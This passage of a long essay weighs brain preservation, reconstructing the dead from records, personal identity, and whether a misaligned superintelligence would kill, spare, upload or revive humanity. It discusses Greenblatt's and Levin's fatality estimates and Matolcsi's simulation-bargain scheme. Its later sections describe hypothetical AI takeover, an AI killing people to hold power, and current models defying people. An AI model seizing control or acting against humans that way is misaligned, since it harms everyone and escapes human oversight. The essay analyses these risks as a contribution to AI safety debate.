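In August 2026 Zeleznikow-Johnston argued that brain preservation weakens this case. On this argument, an enormous gamble on AI looks reasonable only because the alternative is certain death. If dying people had a fair chance of revival, society could take its time making AI safe. Zeleznikow-Johnston also finds it odd to believe both that superintelligence will soon give us near-total power over biology and that a well-preserved brain is beyond saving.

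The effect of preservation on Bostrom's calculation depends heavily on its odds of working. If preservation gives you a 10% chance of another 1,400 years, you can expect 40 + 140 = 180 years without the gamble, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 87%. With a 25% chance, it falls to 72%. Preservation makes haste less attractive, but someone who cared only about their own lifespan would still accept a very high risk.

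A delay is a more realistic alternative than never building superintelligence. Imagine that building it now carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that waiting ten years cuts this to 10%. Most people would live through the delay and be much better off for it, with or without preservation. A woman who is dying this year has a 50% chance if the world hurries. If it waits, she survives only if preservation works and the AI turns out to be safe, so preservation would need to work at least

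0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 56%

of the time for her to prefer the delay. That is well above either survey's median, even before allowing for imperfect preservation.

For people who are dying, preservation is currently a poor substitute for a cure, but it is much better than burial. The odds that it will work could change quickly. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston, researchers trying to decode a memory from a preserved brain expect to succeed within five years.

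## Reconstructing people from records, and whether they would be the same people

Almost no one who has died left a preserved brain. To bring back the rest, a superintelligence would have to work from whatever else survives, such as letters, photographs, DNA and other people's memories of them.

This hope is older than computers. The Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, believed that the living have a duty to resurrect their ancestors. The transhumanists Turchin and Chernyakov write in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead* that he suggested doing so by collecting the atoms of the dead. In the 1990s the physicist Frank Tipler proposed that a superintelligence at the end of a collapsing universe would have enough energy to simulate every possible human, including everyone who had ever lived. Most cosmologists now expect the universe to keep expanding,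 so the collapse that Tipler relied on for energy will probably not happen.

### Ways to rebuild a person

The most detailed proposals come from Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*. Three of the methods he describes start from data about one person:

- An AI could take a general model of the human mind and adjust it, adding memories and testing its behaviour until it matches the records. Turchin expects the result to be rough, something like a very advanced chatbot.
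- It could skip the model of the mind and extrapolate, for example by reading all of someone's posts in order and predicting the next one.
- It could simulate the person's whole life, starting from their DNA and early surroundings and making corrections whenever the simulation departs from a known fact.

A crude version of the first method already exists. Igor Kiriluk, a Russian researcher, died suddenly in 2022. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes how people who knew him began building a model of him in January 2026 from about 4,000 pages of messages, scientific papers and his mother's recollections. Several language models plan, write and edit each reply. A close friend thought the result captured his style and slang very well, while others disliked the idea, mostly because of their religion or their views on consciousness. The model often forgets things and keeps bringing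 up his unfinished PhD.

Turchin's most ambitious plan applies the third method to everybody at once:

1. An AI gathers every surviving trace of the past, including DNA from graves, old furniture and soil.
2. It simulates human history from a known starting point and steers it towards events that really happened. Homer has to write the *Iliad*.
3. Whenever a simulated person dies, it saves the state of their mind.
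4. It skips moments of unbearable suffering and works out only their effects.
5. It moves the saved minds into a second simulation, an afterlife that at first looks like the one their religion promised, and gradually teaches them about the real world.

Simulating everyone together is more efficient than simulating people one by one, because any life involves hundreds or thousands of other people, whom a simulation of one person would have to model and then discard. A single piece of evidence can also help reconstruct many people. If the AI learns that a medieval town had a tower, it knows something that everyone in the town knew. Turchin thinks a civilisation that used all the energy of its star could do the computing.

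But steering the simulation can only make it match what somebody recorded. Even identical twins who grow up together have different memories and often quite different characters, so recreating someone's genes and village would not recreate that person. Turchin accepts that uncertainty grows exponentially as the simulation goes further back, and that people who left almost no trace would be either background figures or largely random. He also sees a problem with leaving out the suffering. If the AI can work out how a terrible night changed someone without simulating that night, it may not need the simulation at all. If it can't, an accurate copy of the person has to go through the pain again.

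Another option is to generate all possible minds. Paul Almond, a writer on digital immortality, imagined a technician who has lost someone's brain scan and fills an empty file with random ones and zeros from a quantum device. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so the file matches the lost scan in one of them. In nearly all the others, almost certainly including the technician's own, the file contains garbage.

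### The missing bits

As a rough guess, a reconstruction would need 10^11 bits of information, or 12.5 gigabytes, to pick out one person from all possible people, with errors no larger than the ordinary changes in a person from one day to the next. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* puts the storage capacity of the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 bits, but recording the strengths of all the synapses in one brain would take about 5 × 10^14 bits. The guess of 10^11 assumes that much of this detail is redundant or common to all humans.

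Now suppose that someone recorded every word a person ever said. PsyPost's *Do women really talk more than men?* reports averages of 13,349 words a day for women and 11,950 for men. Taking about 12,650 words a day for 75 years gives

12,650 × 365 × 75 ≈ 3.5 × 10^8 words.

At 150 words a minute and the 39 bits per second that Coupé, Oh and colleagues measured in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), each word carries about 16 bits, so a lifetime of speech contains

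3.5 × 10^8 × 16 ≈ 5.6 × 10^9 bits.

At one bit per character, the rate for predictable English text, it would be less than 2 × 10^9. Even if we take the higher figure and assume that every bit reveals something new about the speaker, the recordings leave

10^11 − 5.6 × 10^9 ≈ 9.4 × 10^10 bits

unknown. Each unknown bit doubles the number of people who fit the evidence, so there are more than 2^(9 × 10^10) candidates. Written out in full, that number has over 27 billion digits.

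Better records would help, but not enough. At ten bits per second, everything a person did in 75 years of 16-hour days would come to about 1.6 × 10^10 bits. That rate leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which carries most of the information a person puts out, according to a critique that Xie and Alanwar cite. *Behavior cloning for alignment and immortality* proposes collecting lifelong video, which would take up far more than 10^11 bits. But most of those bits would describe walls, roads and other people, and Turchin said in a comment on the proposal that a short text could replace most such footage.

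Could a superintelligence simply try all the candidates? The physicist Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, worked out how much computing is physically possible. The energy of a system limits how many elementary operations it can perform each second. Adding up all the matter in the observable universe since the Big Bang, he found a maximum of about

10^120 ≈ 2^399 operations.

A more recent calculation in *The Observer World* (2026) gives 10^121 operations, or about 2^402. At one operation per candidate, a machine the size of the universe that had been searching since the beginning of time could try every possibility for at most about 400 missing bits. That is 50 bytes, roughly a line of text. If checking each candidate took 10^20 operations, which seems modest for a human mind, the limit would fall to about 330 bits. A quantum computer can search a list of N items in about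 √N steps, which would at best raise the 400-bit limit to about 800 bits.

Waiting wouldn't help either, because on Lloyd's formula the total number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so a universe ten times as old could cover fewer than seven more bits. No exhaustive search could cover the missing 94 billion bits, and Tipler's own upper bound on the number of possible humans, 10^(10^70), would mean searching even more possibilities.

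An intelligent machine wouldn't search like that. It might directly build a mind that fits every known fact about Archimedes, just as people can solve x + 3 = 7 without trying every number. But a vast number of other minds would fit equally well, and the records wouldn't show which of them was his. The same problem arises with the hospital patients who never answered their letter.

Turchin's way around this relies on other universes. Suppose Bob wants to revive his friend John but remembers only that John's surname was Smith or Simpson, so he tosses a quantum coin to choose. If John's surname was Smith, Bob revives the wrong man in half of the resulting branches. But there may be another universe where Bob's friend was John Simpson, and that Bob, tossing the same kind of coin, revives John Smith in half of his branches. Across both universes, there is as much of each John as before, so nobody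 has been lost.

With billions of missing bits instead of one, the scheme needs an unimaginable number of universes, and people in enough of them have to take part. Even if both conditions are met, Bob probably gets a stranger with a familiar manner while his own friend wakes up in a universe Bob can never reach, which is far from what most people would mean by bringing John back.

### Could modest evidence be enough?

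The calculation of missing bits treats every unknown bit as independent of the known ones. There is a good reply to it, which the blogger Alicorn gives in *AI Reading Group Thoughts (2/?)*, a post about what it calls reconstructive psychosurgery. Perhaps humans can't differ in all that many ways. A mind might grow from something like four hundred thousand "seeds", each with a small range of values. If each had eight possible values, which takes three bits, a person would need only

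400,000 × 3 = 1.2 million bits.

The text files behind Kiriluk's model hold about 34 million bits before compression, which might already be all that a good enough intelligence needs to reconstruct the person.

Alicorn compared human traits to those of creatures in an old Pokémon game, where a player can work out from a creature's other statistics whether it is one of the rare "shiny" ones. Human traits might have similar hidden connections. Scott, a friend in the same discussion, compared the AI to an alien engineer who has seen only videos of cars from the outside. If the engineer had to build something that moves, sounds and refuels like a car, it might well build an internal combustion engine.

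*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) uses the rates at which people learn and forget to estimate that an adult remembers about 10^9 bits. Estimates based on the number of synapses are much higher. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* mentions counts of 10^13 to 10^15 synapses, with a few bits in each, but adds that the brain is highly redundant and that some synapses may not contribute to memory. If Landauer is right, a lifetime of recorded speech contains more bits than the speaker's memory.

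They may be the wrong bits, though. People ask for the salt thousands of times and may never mention what frightened them most at age six. Alicorn also gives the opposite case of dreams that someone never described, opinions they never had reason to voice, or things that mattered only between them and another person who is also dead. Hidden connections could help an AI infer from the way a man wrote that he was shy, but it is much harder to see how they could supply the name of a girl he once met on a train. So the reply is fairly convincing for character but weak for memories.

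Supporters of reconstruction can answer that many memories don't matter. One commenter pointed out that no online record would contain the faces he had seen at the gym the day before. Someone else replied that waking up without many such minor memories would be fine. People forget most of their lives anyway, and families usually regard a relative with brain damage as the same person. But even if 99.9% of the 10^11 bits didn't matter, the remaining 100 million would still be far more than any search could cover, so the AI would have to infer nearly all of them from the records.

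Experiments with living people could help settle this, because the subjects can check the results. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes a model of Turchin that he built from lists of facts about himself and kept correcting. After about a month of work, he judged it 70% right on facts, 20% right on what he calls "vibe", and almost unable to produce new ideas as good as his own. These scores are weak evidence, because Turchin was grading his own model and had chosen the facts himself.

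A better test would have volunteers record their conversations for several years while also writing a private diary that no AI sees. Different AIs would then reconstruct each volunteer from growing amounts of the recordings and answer questions about what is in the diary. If minds vary in only a few ways, accuracy should keep rising towards how consistently the volunteers answer the same questions themselves, even on subjects they never talked about, but if minds have many independent parts, it should level off far below that. Levelling off early might only show that the AI was too weak, but if much stronger models stopped at the same level, the information probably wasn't in the recordings. Kiriluk's brain is in cryonic storage, so if anyone ever learns to read memories from such brains, they could also check his model against it.

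### Is the revived person the original?

Suppose a reconstruction produces a woman who seems to be someone's dead grandmother. Turchin and Chernyakov separate two questions about her. Informational identity is how similar her mind is to the original, which someone could measure if they had both. Observer identity is whether she really is the grandmother or a new person who is just like her. Interviewing her couldn't settle the second question, because a perfect copy would give the same answers as the original.

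Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes a later person the same as an earlier one. On the bodily view, a person lasts as long as the same living body does, or at least the same brain. On the psychological view, a person lasts as long as each stage of a life inherits memories, intentions and character from the one before. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care about the psychological links themselves, whether or not they add up to identity. These views give quite different verdicts:

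| View | Exact scan, running on a computer | Accurate reconstruction from records | Near match | Several copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | Someone new | Someone new | Someone new | All of them are new |
| Psychological continuity | The same person, if copying counts as inheriting | Disputed | Probably someone new | None of them is the original |
| Parfit | About as good as surviving | About as good, if any cause will do | Partly as good | Each is about as good as surviving |

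The bodily view is the least favorable to revival. Someone revived by repairing a preserved brain could be the same person, if a long pause doesn't break continuity, but an emulation or anything built from records could not. The view also gives some support to Fedorov's plan to collect atoms. However, the body replaces its atoms throughout life, and many of them later become part of other people, so there may not be enough for everyone.

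On the psychological view, a lot depends on where memories come from. A scanned man's memory of his wedding comes from the wedding, through his brain and the scanner, while a reconstructed man's comes from photographs, his sister's stories and an AI's guesses about the rest. Even if every detail is accurate, many philosophers would say the reconstructed man doesn't remember the wedding, any more than a well-informed biographer does. With Almond's random generator, nothing connects the wedding to the memory, so any match would be a coincidence.

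The possibility of several copies is a problem for any view that bases personal identity on psychology. In the 1950s the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man called Charles who wakes up with what seem to be all of Guy Fawkes's memories. The same thing could happen to Charles's brother Robert. They can't both be Fawkes, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim, so Williams concluded that neither is Fawkes. Defenders of the psychological view often add a rule that a person survives only if there is a single successor. Whether the grandmother has come back would then depend on whether an AI is running another copy of her in a different building, which seems odd.

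Parfit concluded instead that identity is not what matters. He imagined that surgeons put each half of his brain into a new body, and that both of the people who woke up remembered his life. If only one half had survived, he would have counted it as survival, and he didn't see how a double success could be a failure. He concluded that having two successors is about as good as having one. On his view, the question of whether the woman is "really" the grandmother can be empty, meaning that someone who knew everything about how she came to exist and how she resembles the original would have nothing further to find out.

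Turchin's position is close to the psychological view, but more permissive. He thinks that if there is no soul, a copy is the same person as long as it couldn't tell the difference from the inside, even if it could compare itself with the original. The comparison matters because a mind that lacks a memory may not sense that anything is missing. According to its builder, Kiriluk's model detects no imperfections in itself, although his friends can list several.

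An AI that worked from records would almost always produce a near match, so near matches matter more in practice than exact ones. Some people argue that a near match is good enough if it differs from the original by less than the original changed in an ordinary year. But a person changes over a year because of what happens to them, and they usually remember some of it. A near match could be just as similar overall and still remember growing up with a brother who never existed. Parfit's approach handles this best because the psychological links he cares about come in degrees. A near match with most of someone's character and a quarter of their real memories would preserve part of what matters, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that was enough.

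Whether a reconstruction is good enough also depends on who wants the revival. Turchin distinguishes immortality for others from immortality for oneself. Bob may be content with anyone who matches his memories of John, which are patchy and so easy to match, but John wanted to go on living himself. A grieving family could be happy with a behavioural model that has no experiences. In the discussion of Kiriluk's model, one commenter argued that language models have probably learned shortcuts for producing the words that go with a feeling, much as a novelist can write a weeping character while drinking coffee. If so, a model of John could comfort his friends without doing anything for John.

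### Reviving the species

Restoring humanity as a species avoids most of these problems. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, propose a lunar archive for whoever lives on Earth after human extinction. They think a new intelligent species might take about 100 million years to evolve. Erosion and movement of the Earth's crust would destroy most records on Earth by then, but the Moon's surface hardly changes.

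The archive would need at least about 100 gigabytes, or 8 × 10^11 bits, only eight times the rough figure for one person. It would include DNA from hundreds of people, to prevent inbreeding. A full human genome takes up about 700 megabytes, but since people's genomes are about 99.9% the same, the archive could store one in full and only the differences for the others. If two people differ at three million places, and each difference takes 34 bits to record, that is

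3,000,000 × 34 ÷ 8 ≈ 13 megabytes

per person, or 6.5 gigabytes for 500 people. This leaves plenty of room for books, films and the text of Wikipedia.

Digital data would probably survive under a few metres of lunar soil. Cells are harder to preserve because they would need constant temperatures below −196 °C, which exist in permanently shadowed craters near the poles. Even there, radioactive potassium in the tissue would damage them. Turchin and Denkenberger have little hope that frozen embryos would stay viable for that long. Whoever found this material would have to build a living human cell from damaged samples and written instructions, then find a substitute for a womb.

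People have taken small steps towards such an archive, but none comes close to a plan for reviving anyone. The Arch Mission Foundation told Scientific American that it planned to land a giant library on the Moon, and Astronomy's *How the Moon can save Earth* reports that a data storage unit arrived there in February 2024 aboard the lander Odysseus, which fell on its side. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) suggests that early space settlements could maintain a backup.

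The chances of humans being remade from archived genomes are poor in any case. The catastrophe has to kill every human but spare other life, and no similar disaster can follow. A new civilisation must arise, or aliens must visit. The archive has to last, and somebody has to find it. The finders must then be able and willing to make humans. If each of these seven conditions had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be less than 1%. After an AI takeover the wait could be much shorter, because the AI itself could keep the genomes.

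Even a complete success would leave the first children without human parents. Turchin and Denkenberger think it would be ethical to recreate humans only together with their culture, and cite feral children, who grow up without human company. They want the archive to include long recordings of family life and child-rearing, which an advanced AI could use to create a suitable environment. Films can show how a mother calms a crying baby, but babies learn to speak from people who answer them. For at least the first generation, machines or members of another species would have to do this.

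Much of human culture isn't in any archive either. As with mirror-making at Zeiss, nobody could write down all the ordinary skills and jokes that people share. The nearest historical example of reviving a culture from records is Hebrew, which survived for many centuries mainly in prayer and writing before people made it an everyday spoken language again in the late nineteenth century. But the people who revived it had human parents and already spoke other languages, and there had always been someone who could read Hebrew aloud.

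## Whether a misaligned superintelligence would keep or revive people

The ability to revive people would not give a superintelligence a reason to do it. People still know how to build steam locomotives, but they scrapped nearly all of them. Anyone who expects a misaligned AI to store people's brains, let alone run them again, has to explain how that would serve the AI's own goals.

### What an indifferent AI would do

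In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares concludes that an AI that neither likes nor dislikes humans would kill everyone. It could use the energy in plants and animals, and if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and he thinks killing them would be easier than guarding against that. People might not stay useful to the AI, because if it were capable enough, it could turn the atoms in their bodies into something that served it better. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and those that remain are alive mostly because some people like them.

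Some people reply that the solar system is so big that an AI could easily leave us the Earth. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, calculates that the Earth receives about 4.54 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune of $170 billion would be

170,000,000,000 × 4.54 × 10^−10 ≈ $77,

and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. A low price matters only to someone who wants the thing at least a little. But at such a low price, an AI would need only a very weak reason to keep people alive, and several writers think it might have one.

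### Caring a little

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates how much an AI would give up by sparing people. The main loss would come from delay, because an AI that wants to settle as much of the universe as possible can reach slightly less of it if it starts later, as distant galaxies move out of reach. It could build factories at full speed until it was able to make shelters, move everyone into them, and then carry on, even if its industry boiled the oceans. Greenblatt thinks this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. Preserving the Earth's environment as well would probably still take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

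*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly nice"?* (2024) collects a long exchange on whether an AI would care even slightly about people. Paul Christiano argues that humans are the only intelligent minds we have observed, and that they would spend far more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weaker creatures. AI also learns from human writing, and its training rewards it for treating people well. Christiano therefore finds it strange to be confident that an AI would care a million times less than humans do. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

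Soares replies that there are many ways to care about people, and that most would turn out badly for us. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, describes an AI that grants every human wish within a small budget, including someone's wish for humanity to end. Another AI might preserve people but edit them, as a kind person with enough power might remove painful parasites from nature. A third might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

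Christiano thinks ordinary kindness is less fragile than this, because someone who sees that a creature hates their help will usually try something else. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubts that such kindness would survive once a mind had thought about it for long enough. The mind might decide that the people who happened to be alive weren't special, and prefer to create new beings that it liked better. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

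One example of a kind species is too little evidence to estimate how likely AI is to be kind, but it makes it hard to defend being nearly certain that AI won't care at all. However, the kindness Christiano describes is respect for the wishes of creatures that already exist, which would give an AI a reason to spare living people but no obvious reason to revive dead ones.

### Peaches and apples

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that an agent can care slightly about something without devoting any resources to it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 will buy peaches every time, rather than spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still prefer to use every galaxy for something else. If it could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be a whole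 galaxy, with something like a hundred billion stars.

Another commenter made the rival use more concrete. Suppose that the best possible computer performs 10^35 operations per second for each kilogram of its mass, and that a comfortable life for an 80-kilogram person takes up a hundred times that person's weight. Turned into computers, the same matter could perform

10^35 × 80 × 100 ≈ 10^39 operations

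every second. By the commenter's estimate, all the computers in the world today would need about three billion years to do as much.

Greenblatt answered that the shopper has a slight preference, while he means a willingness to give up a small share of what one has. People are often willing to do this. He thinks even a fairly utilitarian person probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would spare nobody, but he doesn't think a superintelligence has to be like that.

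Both are right about the kind of mind they describe, and nobody knows which kind a superintelligence would have. The objection does show that an AI might not spare people even if doing so took few resources and it had some preference for human survival. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave only about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. Much of his optimism comes from the possibility that someone else would compensate the AI for doing so.

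### Selling people to aliens

An AI that cared only about paperclips might scan human brains and keep the scans, in case it later met aliens who would trade paperclips for them. Soares and Yudkowsky both accept that this could happen. The aliens would have to exist, care about humans and have something the AI wants. They would also have to value people more than whatever else they could get from the AI.

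The AI wouldn't know in advance what its customers would want. Some might want living humans on their own planet, others a zoo, and others an untouched set of scans to study. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought this favoured storage, because an AI that kept good scans and a record of the solar system could rebuild most of what any buyer asked for. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something almost as bad for people as death. He agrees that a paused upload that never runs again is dead. But running a few uploads takes so few resources that he expects an AI would do it if it had any motive to.

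Soares doesn't think any of this should change the warning that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. He thinks the sale of backups to aliens is too specific an outcome to be likely, and most people would call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and ran a copy of them much later. The aliens might also buy several copies of the same person, or alter the copies before waking them. He compares asking for a caveat to demanding that seat belt advice mention the possibility that nobody can really die. The comparison is fair if the question is whether to fear a takeover, but less so if the question is whether an AI would keep scans, since a possible sale is one of the better reasons to keep them.

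### Bargains with strangers, and doubts about reality

An AI might also bargain with parties it never meets. In acausal trade, two agents who can't communicate each predict what the other would do, and each treats the other well because it expects the same in return. For example, humans who had built a safe superintelligence might reward AIs in other worlds that spared the humans there.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turns this into a concrete plan, which relies on an AI's doubt about whether its world is real:

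1. Humanity, or a similar species, builds a safe superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It runs many simulations of worlds that are about to build advanced AI, good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
3. If a simulated AI takes over but commits itself to leaving the humans free and unharmed, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a server to run on.
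4. An AI that takes over the real world can't tell which kind of world it is in, so it may spare the humans just in case.

Suppose the AI wants as many planets as possible and thinks it has a probability p of being in such a simulation. Sparing people costs it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if it isn't, so it should spare them if

10p > 1 − p,

which means a probability above 1/11, or about 9%.

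Matolcsi would pay only two planets if the AI killed everyone physically and ran their uploads instead. If we take Greenblatt's figures as a guide, keeping uploads costs about a thousandth as much as preserving the Earth. It would then be worthwhile for any p above about 0.05%. The AI would choose living humans over uploads only if the other eight planets justified the extra cost, which requires

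8p > 0.999 × (1− p),

or a p of more than about 11%. Between those two figures, the AI would do best to destroy everyone's bodies and run the copies. So an offer that Matolcsi meant mainly to protect living people could encourage an AI to upload them all.

Soares objects to bargains of this kind partly because humanity's chance of success may be extremely small. If success depended on 75 coin flips all landing the right way, the chance would be one in 2^75, or about one in 4 × 10^22, and the winners would struggle to offer enough resources in exchange for even one star in the worlds that lost. Matolcsi thinks the chance is much higher, especially if one starts counting 200 years ago, when more outcomes were open. Soares also doubts that the winners would know what a losing AI wanted, and suspects they would have better uses for their planets. Matolcsi replies that the simulators can observe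 what their own AIs want, and promises to use his share of any future in which humanity succeeds to carry out the plan.

The plan is coherent, but it relies on an AI taking seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, and binding itself permanently before it is clever enough to check. The AI must also care about planets outside the world it can see. Nobody has any evidence about how a superintelligence would reason about this.

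### Humans as evidence and insurance

A superintelligence might want to study where it came from. If it expected to meet aliens, the history of the species that built it could help it predict what they would be like. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin suggests that people could be useful in simulations of the past that help explain why no aliens have appeared. *AI 2027* also mentions study as one reason for storing scans.

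But curiosity would give an AI only a limited reason to keep people. A single generation of humans might provide more than enough data, and each further year of study would probably teach the AI less than the one before. If most civilisations end up replacing themselves with AI, it could learn more about aliens by studying other AIs than by studying people. An AI that wanted to recreate history accurately would have to include the wars and famines. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that being valued as historical relics would be horrible for people.

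Turchin has also suggested that an AI might keep humans as a kind of insurance. He thinks a young AI should see at least a 10% chance that it is in a simulation and about a 10% chance that it will meet aliens. In each case he gives a 10% chance that having preserved humans would make a difference to whether the AI survives. Preserving them would therefore remove a risk of about

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 2%.

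He compares this with the material needed for a space station that gave everyone an apartment, which would be about 1,000 cubic kilometres, or roughly a billionth of the Earth's volume. A 2% better chance of survival would be well worth that much material, although all four inputs are guesses.

But scans might give an AI much the same insurance as keeping people alive. A critic of Turchin's argument suggested that an AI could wipe out humanity and keep a few yottabytes of genomes and brain wiring for later use. That is about what the earlier estimate of 525 terabytes per person implies, since eight billion people would need 4.2 yottabytes. Turchin replied that scanning would take a lot of resources for a young AI, so it might keep people alive until it had more, when their atoms would matter less to it. The critic answered that chemical preservation or freezing would take few resources, even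 for a young AI.

If a superintelligence can revive people easily, it has less reason to keep them alive in the meantime. *Epistle to the successor*, an open letter to a future AI, tries to counter this reasoning by warning that eliminating humanity and resurrecting it later would probably take a lot of resources, perhaps more than preserving it. That may be true of the whole biosphere, but nobody knows whether it is true of human minds.

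### How Greenblatt gets to 50%

Greenblatt combines these motives with the ways an AI might kill people, and estimates what would happen if misaligned AI took over. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He counts three causes of death:

| Cause | Deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion makes the Earth unliveable | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
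| The AI wants people dead, or changes them so much that it amounts to death | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The AI kills people to win or keep power | About 25% of people on average, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |

The first row depends on the motives for preservation. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small reason to keep humans alive, from its own values or from trade. He then allows a 20% chance that a small reason isn't enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, it might be racing other AIs, or it might simply never get around to something so unimportant to it. This leaves

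0.85 × 0.8 = 68%,

or about 70%. He raises the figure a little because some AIs would have a much stronger reason, and others wouldn't want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance of mass death from expansion.

If the three extinction risks are independent, the total is

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 22%,

which Greenblatt puts at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people killed is

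0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%.

This is an average over very different outcomes and not a forecast that half of humanity will die.

Greenblatt counts an uploaded person as alive if they would accept being uploaded after thinking it over, and as dead if they wouldn't or if an AI rewired them to approve of it. He defines extinction as everyone being dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover. Humans whom the AI creates later don't count as survivors unless they are really continuations of people now living, so restarting the species from stored genomes would not undo an extinction. He says that counting unwanted uploads as deaths makes little difference to his numbers, because he expects that an AI that wanted to respect people's wishes would use slightly more resources and leave them their bodies.

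The 85% is the weakest part of the calculation. In his later comments Greenblatt put the chance of sufficient care at 35%, and the chance that trade would provide a sufficient reason at 75%, if the AI is interested in acausal trade at all. If these were independent and every AI was interested, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%.

But some AIs might have no interest in trading with parties they never meet, and Greenblatt agrees that the two chances are linked, since both depend on how common it is for minds to care about others. So the figure should be lower on his own assumptions. He has become a little more pessimistic, and later gave about a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something as bad to them.

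### Few deaths or nearly everyone

In 2026 Levin, another writer on AI risk, argued that outcomes between safety and extinction are unlikely. People who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. Levin compares the situation to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills only some of the passengers.

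He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate how many galaxies it would lose by a given choice. Current models defy people mostly when they slip into a confused or malicious persona, and a superintelligence in a similar state might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

Levin's overall forecast, which doesn't assume a takeover, is a 63% chance that superintelligence kills under 1% of people and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers outright extinction and a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo. He puts the expected share of deaths after a takeover at about 89%. His figures give this result if takeovers make up the last two cases and half of humanity dies in the middle one:

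(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 89%.

His argument is most convincing for an AI only somewhat stronger than humanity, which would have reason to fear resistance. Greenblatt agrees that such an AI is more likely to kill on a large scale. But a far stronger AI could disarm people without killing them, or move them to shelters before they understood what was happening. Greenblatt notes that the killings at the end of *AI 2027* hardly affect the AI's hold on power, so fear of resistance can't explain them. If Levin is right that rogue AIs tend to be irrational, arguments about trade and simulations are also much weaker, because they depend on the AI calculating carefully.

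Greenblatt and Levin agree that the dispute shouldn't much change what people do about AI. A takeover that killed a quarter of humanity would still be a catastrophe worth great effort to prevent.

### Would possible revival make extinction less bad?

If an AI killed everyone but kept good scans, some of the dead might live again. That seems better than losing them for good, but only if they would want the life they got.

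Consent to being uploaded or revived is hard to establish. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought most people would choose to be uploaded once they understood the alternatives, but said their agreement would mean little if an AI had made death the only other option. Another pointed out that many religious people would rather die and trust their souls to go on than live as uploads in an alien zoo. An AI could ask a dead person only by running the copy, which that person may have objected to. It could try to predict their answer from the scan, but it would then be deciding for them with nobody to check its judgment.

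Whoever holds the scans also has more power over people than any human ruler has had. They can pause a person, edit their memories, copy them a thousand times or run them for a million years. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that puts everyone's digital minds in a simulated world and leaves them alone. The first people to master that world become its permanent dictators, and everyone else has no prospect of escape until the stars die out.

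Trade creates a further danger. If someone far away would pay to have people treated well, an AI could also threaten to treat them badly. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, but says it could lead to outcomes worse than death. Suppose a mistreated copy's life is ten times as bad as a good life is good. Storage is then better for people than destruction only if the chance p of good treatment, given that the AI runs the copy at all, satisfies

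p > 10 × (1 − p),

which means a chance above 10/11, or about 91%. Someone who expected worse treatment might reasonably prefer that the AI kept no scans.

Even if the AI treated people perfectly, most of the loss would remain. Humanity would no longer decide what happens to it, and no more children would be born unless the AI allowed it. If the AI gave people a billionth of the universe, it would keep the rest. Greenblatt, who is relatively optimistic about survival, expects the long-run future to be much less good after a takeover even if nobody dies. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity ending up in a terrarium would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

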